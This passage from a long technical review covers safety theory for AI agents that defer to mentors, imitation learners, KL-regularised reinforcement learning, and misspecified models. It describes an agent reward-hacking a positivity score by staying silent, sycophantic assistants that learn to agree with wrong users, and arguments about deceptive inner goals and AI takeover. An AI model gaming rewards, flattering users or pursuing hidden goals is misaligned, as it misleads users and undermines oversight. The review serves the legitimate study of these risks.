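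Another reader, commenting on a copy of the post, described the agent as a conservative that "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance." Stuart Armstrong (2020) makes a similar point in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* with the example of a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether the agent should press the button depends on whether it starts a launch or cancels one. Armstrong argues that designers have no guidance on how to set β and that the best value may vary by situation.

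The zero condition partly answers Armstrong. If a launch is under way, doing nothing is unprecedented too. If both events are simple enough for the agent's β, pressing the button and waiting each have a pessimistic value of zero, and the mentor decides. The agent would get this wrong if β were high enough to give pressing a value of zero but too low to do the same for waiting. The agent also needs a mentor who can answer before the missiles land.

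*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests ways to reduce the drawbacks of pessimism. Designers could make the agent pessimistic about only some questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and let it use its ordinary expectations for everything else. They could also look for training methods that force harmful models to be more complicated, so that less pessimism would be enough. The post argues that if the agent were still too timid, that would be a graceful failure instead of a catastrophe. This is fair when the alternative is a reckless agent, but less so in Armstrong's example, where a timid agent fails to stop the missiles.

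### A simpler successor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious but maximises its ordinary expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large. An agent used to rewards near 1 therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. If L is 999 and the agent sees a 0.2 per cent chance that every later reward will be −999, its expected value is at most −1, the threshold at which it hands over to a mentor.

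The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times, for stretches that grow longer but start less often. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to prove a bound on how fast the agent catches up with the best of several mentors, which the 2020 theorems couldn't provide. But under the schedule in their theorem, mentors give up control slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would still be choosing about 70 per cent of the actions around the millionth step, and about 4 per cent around the trillionth.

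The new safety bound no longer depends on the agent's initial belief in the true environment. For any event that a program can check, a large enough L ensures that the agent never causes it before a mentor does, and each extra bit in the shortest such program doubles the L required. The protection still comes from models in the agent's set in which rewards drop to −L as soon as the event occurs, because no experience from before the event counts against them.

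Ebtekar and Cohen say that their agent can't be computed and that it doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. A large L keeps the agent from achieving any result that a short program can recognise and that would take more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe. They also acknowledge that their guarantee relies on mentors never causing the bad event, even when a mentor takes over in a situation that the agent created, as in the coin-flip example. The agent might build a second agent without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the new one.

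## What does an agent that imitates a mentor learn, and what does it never see?

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent watches a mentor but chooses its own actions by the reward it expects from them. An imitator ignores reward and tries to act as the mentor would. It needs a model of the mentor's choices, but it doesn't have to learn how the world responds to them, as *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) points out.

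In the earlier example, action A gives a reward of 0.5 and B gives 0.8. Suppose the mentor always takes A because they wrongly believe that B gives 0.3. If a pessimistic agent shared this belief, a few tries of B would correct its estimate, but the imitator has no estimate of B's reward to correct. It learns that the mentor takes A, so it takes A too. It would keep doing so even if someone told it B's true reward, because it doesn't use rewards to choose its actions.

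An imitator can learn how its mentor reacts to results. If a doctor stops prescribing a drug after two patients react badly, an imitator that models the doctor's choices as depending on the whole history can learn to stop as well. But if the doctor never prescribes some other drug, neither of them ever sees that drug's effects.

The imitator also never sees what the mentor would do in situations that haven't come up, and its own mistakes can lead it into them. Suppose it makes one mistake in 10,000 actions in the kinds of situation the mentor gets into. Over a task of 100 steps, that would average 0.01 mistakes. But after the first mistake it may be somewhere the mentor has never been, and get every later step wrong. An older bound that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review grows with the square of the task's length, so here it would be at most one mistake per task on average.

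Earlier theory dealt with tasks that restart, like a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted guarantees for agents that can't restart, such as a driving agent with only one car, or a sales representative who emails clients and can't start a relationship over once it has gone wrong.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Their imitator starts with some belief in each of a countable set of mentor models, and they again assume realizability. At each step it does the following:

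1. Rank the mentor models by how much it currently believes them.
2. Keep each model whose belief is at least α times the combined belief of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, defer to the mentor.

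The imitator updates its beliefs only on steps where the mentor acts, because its own actions are not evidence of what the mentor would do.

Suppose there are two mentor models, X and Y, which the imitator believes equally, and α is 0.1.

| | Model X | Model Y | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Defers | – | – | 0.3 |

If X is true, the mentor takes A on 90% of the steps where the imitator defers. Overall, A then happens with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 and B with probability 0.13, close to the mentor's own 0.9 and 0.1.

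Each time the mentor takes A, the posterior ratio of X to Y rises by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Each B divides it by 4. The imitator drops Y once the ratio passes 9, so nine As and one B from the mentor are enough. At a query rate of 0.3, ten mentor actions take about 33 steps. X is then the only model the imitator keeps, so the lowest probabilities add up to 1 and the imitator never defers again.

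If Y is true, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that the mentor starts with six As in a row, which would also push the ratio past 9. The imitator would then copy X permanently, because it would no longer defer and so would never see the mentor's actions again, and nothing else can change its beliefs.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most α divided by the probability the imitator initially gave that model. In this example the bound is 20 per cent. Lowering α to 0.001 would reduce the bound to 0.2 per cent, but the imitator would need 18 As in a row to drop Y, and would defer more often in the meantime.

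This imitator defers when it doesn't know what the mentor would do, whereas the pessimistic agent defers when it expects the mentor to get more reward. If two models of the mentor that the imitator still considers have agreed about every situation so far but disagree about a new one, it asks the mentor what to do when that situation arises. It never asks about the consequences of an action.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

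To test the method, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the travel agent decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four features give twelve probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are 531,441 mentor models. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one.

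In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator deferred to the mentor an average of 486.75 times per run (± 52.63), and no client ever quit. Clients make requests on about three-eighths of the steps, and on the others there is nothing to do under any of the models. The imitator therefore deferred on about 4 per cent of the requests and handled the rest by itself.

An example from one run shows how cautious the imitator is. After 1,000 steps, its most probable model gave one set of features a probability of 0.22 for the second client. The imitator chose that set with a probability of only 0.11, because another model it had kept gave that lower figure, even though it rated that model about four million times less probable.

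The experiment was easy because the true mentor was among the models and the next request was random regardless of what the imitator had recommended. So a bad recommendation could lose a client, but it couldn't lead the imitator into a kind of situation that the mentor had never faced.

### Events the mentor would almost never cause

The theory covers environments where mistakes have lasting effects. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time steps has a finite expected value. The imitator may keep querying the mentor forever, but less and less often. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 2,000 queries on average in the first million steps.

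Their bound for this total is extremely loose. For the travel agency, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the imitator starts with equal belief in every model. The true total can't exceed the number of steps, so the theorem doesn't explain the low query rate observed in that experiment.

Their last theorem concerns events the mentor would be unlikely to cause. As long as the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to an action can't be higher than the mentor's. If the imitator defers with probability θ, the action's total probability is then at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the mentor. In the two-model case, B's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.13. These factors multiply over several steps, reaching about 190 after twenty steps with θ at 0.3. An outcome the mentor would cause once in a million tries would then happen at most about 190 times in a million.

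The general theorem has to allow for many more queries over much longer periods. If the mentor would cause an event within t steps with probability p, and p is very small, the bound on the imitator's probability is roughly

t² s / (ln 1/p)³, where s = number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

and w is the initial belief in the true mentor model. The bound does go to zero as p does, but very slowly. In the two-model case with α at 0.001 and 100 steps, it falls below 1 only when p is less than about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰. In practice it therefore says something only about events that the mentor would never cause. For those it gives zero, and the remaining risk is the 0.2 per cent chance that the imitator drops the true model.

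Most theory on imitation assumes a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that people keep devastating events very unlikely, so a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent should worry a designer much more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

The theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who takes it. If clients trust a person's recommendation more than a machine's, even a perfect imitation could lead to different events.

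### An imitator that cannot ask

A standard Bayesian imitator has nobody to defer to. It gives each action the average of the probabilities under all its mentor models, weighted by how strongly it believes each model. If some models give an action a positive probability and others give it zero, the average is above zero.

This matters when designers use the imitator to restrain another agent. Developers of language models train a network to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the original network. They hope that an agent that stays close to an imitation of people won't do anything people wouldn't. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this restraint may be weak.

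The penalty usually measures distance by KL divergence, which is the average of

ln( agent's probability for what it does / imitator's probability for the same thing )

over everything the agent might do. If the imitator gives some course of action one chance in 22,000, the agent can switch to it completely at a cost of about 10, in units called nats. If the imitator gives it no chance, the cost is infinite. A person who would never do something thus provides an absolute barrier, but an imitation of that person that leaves a small probability on it does not. Suppose the person never does it and the imitator does it 0.5 per cent of the time. The imitator is then a very good approximation. An agent that copies the imitator exactly pays nothing, but its distance from the person is infinite.

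(Other measures can be worse. Total variation distance, the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event, would let an agent with a budget of 1 per cent put nearly that much probability on something its mentor would never do, even if the imitation were perfect.)

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable mentor model and halves its initial belief for each extra bit in a model's program. Let E be an event that has never happened before and now happens. For any level of reward below the best achievable, some policy exceeds that level while its distance from the imitator, for the rest of the agent's life, is at most about

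K(reward) + K(E) + K(target) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes, here, the reward function, whether E has happened, and a number that determines when a search for good policies stops. The last term, d, is a small constant. One bit is about 0.7 nats. The bound includes neither the amount of training data nor the number of steps remaining.

The proof uses posterior ratios again:

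1. For every mentor model, construct a twin that acts identically until E happens and then switches to a policy that earns high reward.
2. The twin's program is longer by the number of bits in the bound. If that is 30, the imitator initially believes the twin about a billionth as much as the original.
3. Until E happens, the two models give every action the same probability, so no amount of data changes their ratio.
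4. When E happens, the twins together therefore still hold at least a billionth of the imitator's belief, and the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least that share of its probability.
5. An agent can switch to that policy for a total cost of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it then continues.

The agent can imitate the mentor without penalty until a suitable event occurs. More training data rules out some triggers, because events that have already happened no longer qualify. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, there is always another round-numbered step still to come.

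The pessimistic agent owes its safety to the same kind of untested hypothesis.

| Agent | Untested hypothesis | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | After E, every reward is zero | The agent plans for the worst case, so it avoids causing E |
| Reward-maximiser held close to a Bayesian imitator | After E, the mentor seeks reward without restraint | The agent can behave that way for a small, one-off cost |
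| Imitator that asks | After E, the mentor seeks reward without restraint | The kept models disagree once E happens, so the mentor takes over |

The reward-maximiser looks for the most rewarding behaviour that any hypothesis allows. The imitator that asks its mentor is protected only if α is small enough for it to keep both the ordinary models and their twins.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent would find such a policy, or that a policy with very high reward would be harmful. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues base the claim about harm on an argument from other work that a capable agent could best secure its reward by taking control of it away from people. A tight enough limit on the total distance could still work, but designers would have to know how many bits the simplest trigger and reward-seeking policy need, and nobody has a practical way to calculate that.

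### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They limited the agent's total distance from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

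With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Empty replies take up little space, so the agent could collect many of them, and it even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it did this only part of the time.

The agent used most of its budget at the start. Mixtral assigns a low probability to a silent teacher, but after a few silent turns it predicts more silence, so staying silent then uses very little of the budget. This matches the one-off use of budget in the theorem. A limit on the average distance per token can therefore be misleading. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget the same, silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

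An agent that stays within 10 nats of Mixtral can do things to which Mixtral assigns a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers also find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a judgement, since nobody can measure how far the agent is from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent.

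The experiment supports only part of the theory, by showing that an agent can give up reward once to move a predictive model into a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow. But silence is a simple pattern for reasons unrelated to reward, so the result doesn't confirm that reward-seeking policies are generally simple. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The evidence comes from six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that earned much less reward than the others.

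### Staying close to the imitator that asks

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the restraint. This imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, as long as the true mentor model is among the models it keeps. An agent's distance from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its distance from the mentor, so any limit on the first also applies to the second. If the mentor would never take an action, the penalty for taking it is again infinite.

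These probability limits sometimes rule out every action. In the two-model case, if X predicted that the mentor always takes A and Y predicted always B, both actions would get a probability of zero. The agent must then be able to stop and ask, so someone has to be available to answer. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also expect that staying near human behaviour would limit how far the agent could surpass people. They know of no practical way to approximate the imitator for large models. An ensemble might be a first step, but they are reluctant to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

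Leftover probability is useful to a designer who wants the agent to improve, though one who wants a firm restraint would remove it. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes a way to prepare an imitator for later reinforcement learning by mixing in the average over all plausible mentor policies. The mixture gives some probability to more of the mentor's possible actions, so later training can find the good ones, and it keeps the same performance guarantee as ordinary imitation.

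### Is imitation safe?

An imitator may leave some probability on actions its mentor would never take, which is dangerous mainly when another process searches those actions for reward. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator used by itself would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let everyone die if they had such control. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and one that took control and let everyone die would be imitating them very poorly.

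They answer six counterarguments, most of which describe how part of the imitator could come to pursue its own goals.

- **Directing attention.** Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, that these decisions serve a goal, and that taking over the world would help with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal. The part that makes these decisions has only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest model of its effects ends there.
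- **Simulated beings.** Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings are producing its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of possible worlds. A model that picks from the same range directly, without the beings, is simpler.
- **Simple goals.** David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the first. But no human has ever achieved anything by seizing control of the world first, so the data tell the two apart. A model that acts like a human in most situations and optimally in a few would also be needlessly complicated.
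- **Stories.** In a 2022 story, Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is writing about an AI that takes over, and acts the part. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if someone set it up. Even then, a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author wouldn't produce a plan that works.
- **Simulated planning.** Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter accept that it may, but a planner only outputs a plan, and nothing else in the imitator has to carry it out. Human planning is also far less thorough than the kind that would lead to a takeover.
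- **Deception.** Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a part with its own goals might behave well during training in order to act on them later. Cohen and Hutter say that such a part would have no reason to believe that its world continues after the next training update. Its only useful job would be to approve the imitation, which a fixed "yes" could do as well, so training should wear it away. They admit that this isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design.

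The first two replies depend on the prior. The attention-directing part has never affected anything outside the computation, and the simulated beings have not yet made their mistake. In both cases the harmful hypothesis fits the data as well as the harmless one, and more data can't distinguish them. The imitator is safe from these harmful hypotheses only to the extent that they are more complicated than the harmless ones, which is what Cohen and Hutter try to show.

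The reply to Krueger is consistent with the theorem about Bayesian imitators, whose proof relies on models that act like a human until some event and then seek reward. A model given a billionth of the belief has almost no influence on an imitator that simply draws its actions from its own predictions, but a reward-maximiser can search for that model's behaviour and adopt it. The safety case for imitators therefore doesn't extend to language models that developers train further by reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict the spread of agents that plan over the long term, and to treat imitators separately.

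No human has gained total control over humanity, but this doesn't establish that an agent imitating humans would not try to. Some people may have wanted that control and been unable to get it, and the records contain no example of what people do when they have it. An imitator with roughly human abilities would be no better able to seize control than people are. One that ran much faster, or in millions of copies, might get into situations that no human has faced, and its data would not show what a person would do there.

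## What happens to deference when the true world is not among the agent's models?

The imitator that asks its mentor has guarantees only while the mentor's true policy is among the models it keeps, and the pessimistic agent depends on its world models in a similar way. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) identify two awkward requirements for Bayesian agents that ask for help. The agent's models must include the true one, and its beliefs must be at least approximately computable. They say a finite set of possible environments meets both requirements but is unrealistic in many settings.

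### Where the proofs use the true model

Uehara and Sun's offline guarantee uses realizability to ensure that a policy's worst-case score is never above its true value.

Cohen and Hutter use realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's models, at three points. Because the pessimistic agent's belief in the true world stays above zero, every other model either comes to predict the results of the agent's behaviour correctly or loses all its weight. The agent also has to keep sampling the true world and the true mentor from its beliefs, or it could overlook a better mentor forever. Finally, the safety proof requires the true environment to build the model μ_E and to limit how far the agent's belief in the truth can fall.

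The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed needs only the mentor's policy to be in its set of models. If it isn't, the imitator may take an action more often than the mentor would. Suppose a mentor delivers parcels by road but stays in when the river is high, and every model of the mentor ignores the river. When the river is high, the models all still predict that the mentor will take the road, so no probability is left over for querying the mentor, and the imitator sets out without asking.

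### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day, and a route's value is the chance that the parcel arrives intact. The mentor always takes the road, which is worth 0.7, and the robot has learned this. There is also a side path with a steep drop, where the robot usually breaks its parcel, and a back lane that is better than the road. The robot follows Cohen and Hutter's rules but has only a few world models, none of them true. The table shows what those models predict in three separate cases.

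| Route | True value | Side path overrated | Back lane underrated | Road closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Closed |
| Side path | 0.1 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Back lane | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Robot takes | – | Side path | Road | Side path |

When the models overrate the side path, none of them contains the drop. The path's worst case across the models is 0.85, which beats the road, so the robot takes it on the first day. It doesn't ask the mentor, because it defers only when it expects the mentor to do better, and it expects the mentor to get 0.7. Taking the worst case over a set of models doesn't protect against a danger that all of them omit.

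When the models underrate the back lane, the robot takes the road every day. It expects the mentor to take the road too, so it expects no gain from deferring. Even if it suspected the mentor might choose the lane, it would expect deferring to give a worse result. It loses 0.2 a day by not taking the lane, even though its predictions about the road are exactly right.

In the last case the robot has used the road for a year and predicted its results correctly. Then a flood closes the road, and for the first time the robot has to act on its predictions about the other two routes. The side path has the better worst case, so the robot takes it. Its models disagree a little about that path, so it could defer to the mentor instead. But no model values any route above 0.6, so the mentor can't appear more than 0.1 better. If the random number in the deferral rule is uniform between 0 and 2, the robot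 defers at most one time in twenty.

The robot would behave differently with the much richer set of models that Cohen and Hutter assume. Suppose each model has a twin like μ_E, which predicts zero reward from the moment the robot first takes the side path, and the robot initially believes each twin a thousandth as much as the original. These ratios stay fixed until that trip, whether or not any of the models is true. The robot therefore gives the twins about a thousandth of its total belief, and with β at 0.9995 it must keep at least one of them. The side path's worst case is then zero, so the robot stays on the road. If there are similar twins for the back lane and for staying at home, every option has a worst case of zero when the road closes, and the mentor decides.

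This part of the safety argument can work without realizability if the set contains a twin for every model, not just for the true one. A handful of neural networks trained on the same records is unlikely to include such twins. Even with the twins, the robot never tries the back lane, and nothing guarantees that it will do as well as its mentor.

### Why more trips may not help

The robot on the side path keeps acting on an overestimate even after its parcels break. Suppose it has three models, which put the chance of delivery there at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and it considers them equally likely. After ten trips and one delivery, it considers the 0.85 model about 36 times as likely as the 0.90 model and about 17,600 times as likely as the 0.95 model. It is now nearly certain that the path is worth 0.85, so it takes it again on the eleventh day. It will go on losing 0.6 a day, because none of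 its models has a lower figure. As Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) point out in *Which misspecifications persist*, a purely Bayesian agent can never come to believe in a process that its initial beliefs ruled out.

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that under misspecification, belief concentrates on the models that fit the data best. The measure of fit is again KL divergence, here between the true probabilities of the results and the model's. The divergence is 1.40, 1.76 and 2.38 for the three models of the side path, so all three fit badly, but the first fits best. In Esponda and Pouzo's version of the theorem, belief in worse-fitting models shrinks exponentially with the number of observations.

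Berk's data came from a source that the learner couldn't influence. An agent's data depend on its actions, so the model that fits best can depend on them too. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, therefore defined a steady state for agents with wrong models. For a single agent, it is an action and a belief such that

1. the action is the best one, given the belief, and
2. the belief puts weight only on the models that best fit the results of that action.

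Taking the side path while certain that it is worth 0.85 is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) notes that in many problems, if an agent looks only one step ahead and its action converges, it must converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove a similar result for a patient agent, provided the best-fitting models agree about the actions it takes.

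*Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) later extended the idea to problems in which actions change the state of the world. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) adds a learning method that explores among candidate models and, in the paper's numerical tests, converges to the one that fits best. This helps an agent choose among its models, but the best of them may still fit poorly.

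### An assistant that learns to agree

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash equilibrium to sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with users who are wrong, in *Epistemic Traps*. Their simplified assistant is designed to seek approval and can either agree or give an honest correction. Each of its models has a single parameter, θ, and predicts that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so the assistant can't represent a user who usually approves of both.

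Suppose users really approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of honesty 80 per cent. The best-fitting θ is then

(share of answers that agree) × 0.6 + (share that are honest) × 0.2

An assistant that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6. It concludes that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An assistant that is always honest learns that θ is 0.2 and stays honest. Both behaviours are equilibria. An assistant that agrees more than 75 per cent of the time moves towards always agreeing, and one that agrees less often than that moves towards always being honest. If users approved of each kind of answer less than half the time, neither behaviour would be stable, because following either one would make the other look better. In this model, honesty is the only stable outcome when users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less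 than half.

Xu and colleagues contrast this with an assistant that has correct beliefs about both kinds of answer and so is honest whenever honesty wins more approval. But a better set of models wouldn't be enough to produce those beliefs, because an assistant that estimates approval separately for each kind of answer could still be stuck with a low initial estimate for honesty.

Xu and colleagues also tested six families of language models and report that the models' behaviour changed with the rewards as the theory predicts. This is evidence that the theory describes the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that language models represent approval with anything like a single number.

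### Random exploration with two wrong models

Some agents explore by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a model at random according to their beliefs and acting as if it were true. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyzed such an agent with two actions and two wrong models. If a different action is best under each model, there are three possible patterns. The table illustrates them for a case in which the true average reward is 0.5 for action A and 0.8 for action B, with normally distributed noise.

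| Model V predicts | Model W predicts | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.3 | A 0.4, B 0.7 | Each model fits better on the action it recommends. The agent settles on one of them, partly by chance |
| A 0.6, B 0.55 | A 0.2, B 1.3 | V fits better on both actions. The agent settles on V and takes A, the worse action |
| A 0.9, B 0.7 | A 0.4, B 1.3 | Each model fits worse on the action it recommends. The agent keeps switching |

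In the first row, the agent may settle on V and lose 0.3 per step from then on, because it tried B too few times early on to outweigh the evidence for V from action A. In the last row, the agent keeps taking the worse action some of the time, however much data it gathers. Dai and colleagues show that the total loss grows in proportion to time in both cases.

Settling on the wrong model is the greater danger for deference. Once the agent has nearly stopped believing one of the two models, it has little disagreement left to prompt it to ask a question. Thompson sampling wouldn't lead the delivery robot to try the back lane either, since the lane isn't the best route under any of the robot's models.

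### Very large sets of models

One response is to make the agent's set of models so large that it must contain the true world. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world model that a program can approximate in a certain sense. This set is still countable, and they consider it large enough that assuming it contains the true world is harmless. They acknowledge that using such a large set is intractable.

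Limiting the programs' running time makes an agent computable in principle, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out for their imitator, but it again becomes doubtful that the true world is among the agent's models. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that no usable set of models could contain an exact description of the physical world, because the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. The world also contains the agent, and people and other programs that may predict what the agent will do.

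A larger set also leaves less initial belief for each model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α, which determines how many mentor models the imitator keeps, a few orders of magnitude below the imitator's initial belief in the true model. The designers have to estimate that belief because they don't know the mentor's true policy. If describing the mentor takes a 100-bit program and each bit halves the belief, the initial belief would be about 10⁻³⁰. With α even smaller than that, the imitator would keep many unlikely models and defer whenever they disagreed.

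### Partial models and worst-case reasoning

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism doesn't require any model to describe the world completely. A partial model gives a set of possible probabilities for the results of each action, and the agent values an action by the lowest expected reward in that set. For example, a partial model might predict that the robot will deliver 60 to 80 per cent of parcels by the road, and anywhere from none to all of them by the side path. The lowest expected reward is then 0.6 for the road and zero for the side path, so the robot takes the road.

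A partial model that gives ranges of probabilities is true as long as the real probabilities stay within those ranges, even if they change from day to day or in response to what the agent has done. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements fairly well but can only put bounds on its predictions of what people will do. Realizability is then a weaker assumption, because the agent's set only needs to contain at least one true partial model.

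Appel and Kosoy define regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the best action is guaranteed to earn under the true partial model. For problems with a limited number of states, they prove that regret over T episodes grows at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithms. Running a hundred times as many episodes therefore raises the bound on total regret tenfold and lowers the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth.

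An agent with low regret must also learn to use any better guarantee in its set of partial models, so it does test unfamiliar actions. If one of those models correctly predicts that the back lane always delivers at least 80 per cent, the robot must eventually do about that well, so it can't stay on the road forever.

The theorem can allow this because a model's guarantees are the same in every episode, whatever happened before. The agent loses at most one episode to a bad trial. The result doesn't cover a mistake that destroys the robot, and it gives no guarantee if every partial model in the set is false. Appel and Kosoy also say their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which proves a similar bound for a family of bandits, likewise leaves open when an efficient version is possible.

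*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for problems without changing states. In the main test, one arm of a bandit pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of paying −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse of the two possibilities. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that take the action with the highest expected reward.

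| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the heavy losses of the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, but did no better than the one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds its median regret was 39.6, about 99 times that of the Bayesian agent. The arms there differ by 0.4 per pull, so this regret equals 99 pulls of the worse arm.

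Every agent in this test had the risky world among its hypotheses, including the misled Bayesian agent, which gave it too little weight. The experiment therefore supports worst-case reasoning when designers can list the dangers but can't assign probabilities to them. It provides no evidence about a danger that nobody has listed, like the drop on the side path.

Aryal and colleagues also describe a bandit with two arms. The first pays between 0.3 and 0.7 on average and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an adversary might be setting the exact chances. Their agent always pulls the second arm. They consider this correct because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payoff. If there is no adversary, and the first arm pays 0.7 on average and the second 0.4, the agent earns an average of 0.3 less per pull than it could and never switches arms.

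### Can the agent notice that its models are wrong?

Bayes' rule compares models only with one another. A designer can add a predictive check, which compares the agent's observations with its models' predictions and hands control to the mentor if they differ too much. On the side path, this check would work quickly. Under the most pessimistic of the robot's models, the chance of at most one delivery in ten trips is about one in three million. If the threshold were one in a hundred, three broken parcels in a row would bring in the mentor. But if the drop destroyed the robot on its first trip, the check would come too late.

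The threshold is hard to choose, because with enough data even a harmless error will become detectable. If a model predicts that the road delivers 70 per cent of parcels and the true figure is 69, the difference will typically reach two standard deviations after about 8,400 trips. An agent that deferred over every detectable error would keep calling its mentor about things that don't matter, but one with a looser threshold would miss some small errors that matter.

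A predictive check can't detect errors about actions the agent doesn't take. The assistant that always agrees expects approval 60 per cent of the time and gets it that often, so it passes, even though it underestimates by half the approval honesty would get. The robot that underrates the back lane also passes every day. The robot that relied on the road passed for a year before the flood, and the check had no results from the side path until the robot had taken it.

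Testing the models on records held back from training has the same limitation, because those records come from the same behaviour. The test would cover other routes if the mentor sometimes took them, but the robot's mentor always takes the road. The robot's prediction for the back lane will therefore stay unchecked until someone sends a parcel that way.

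## When can an agent know enough to ask for help?

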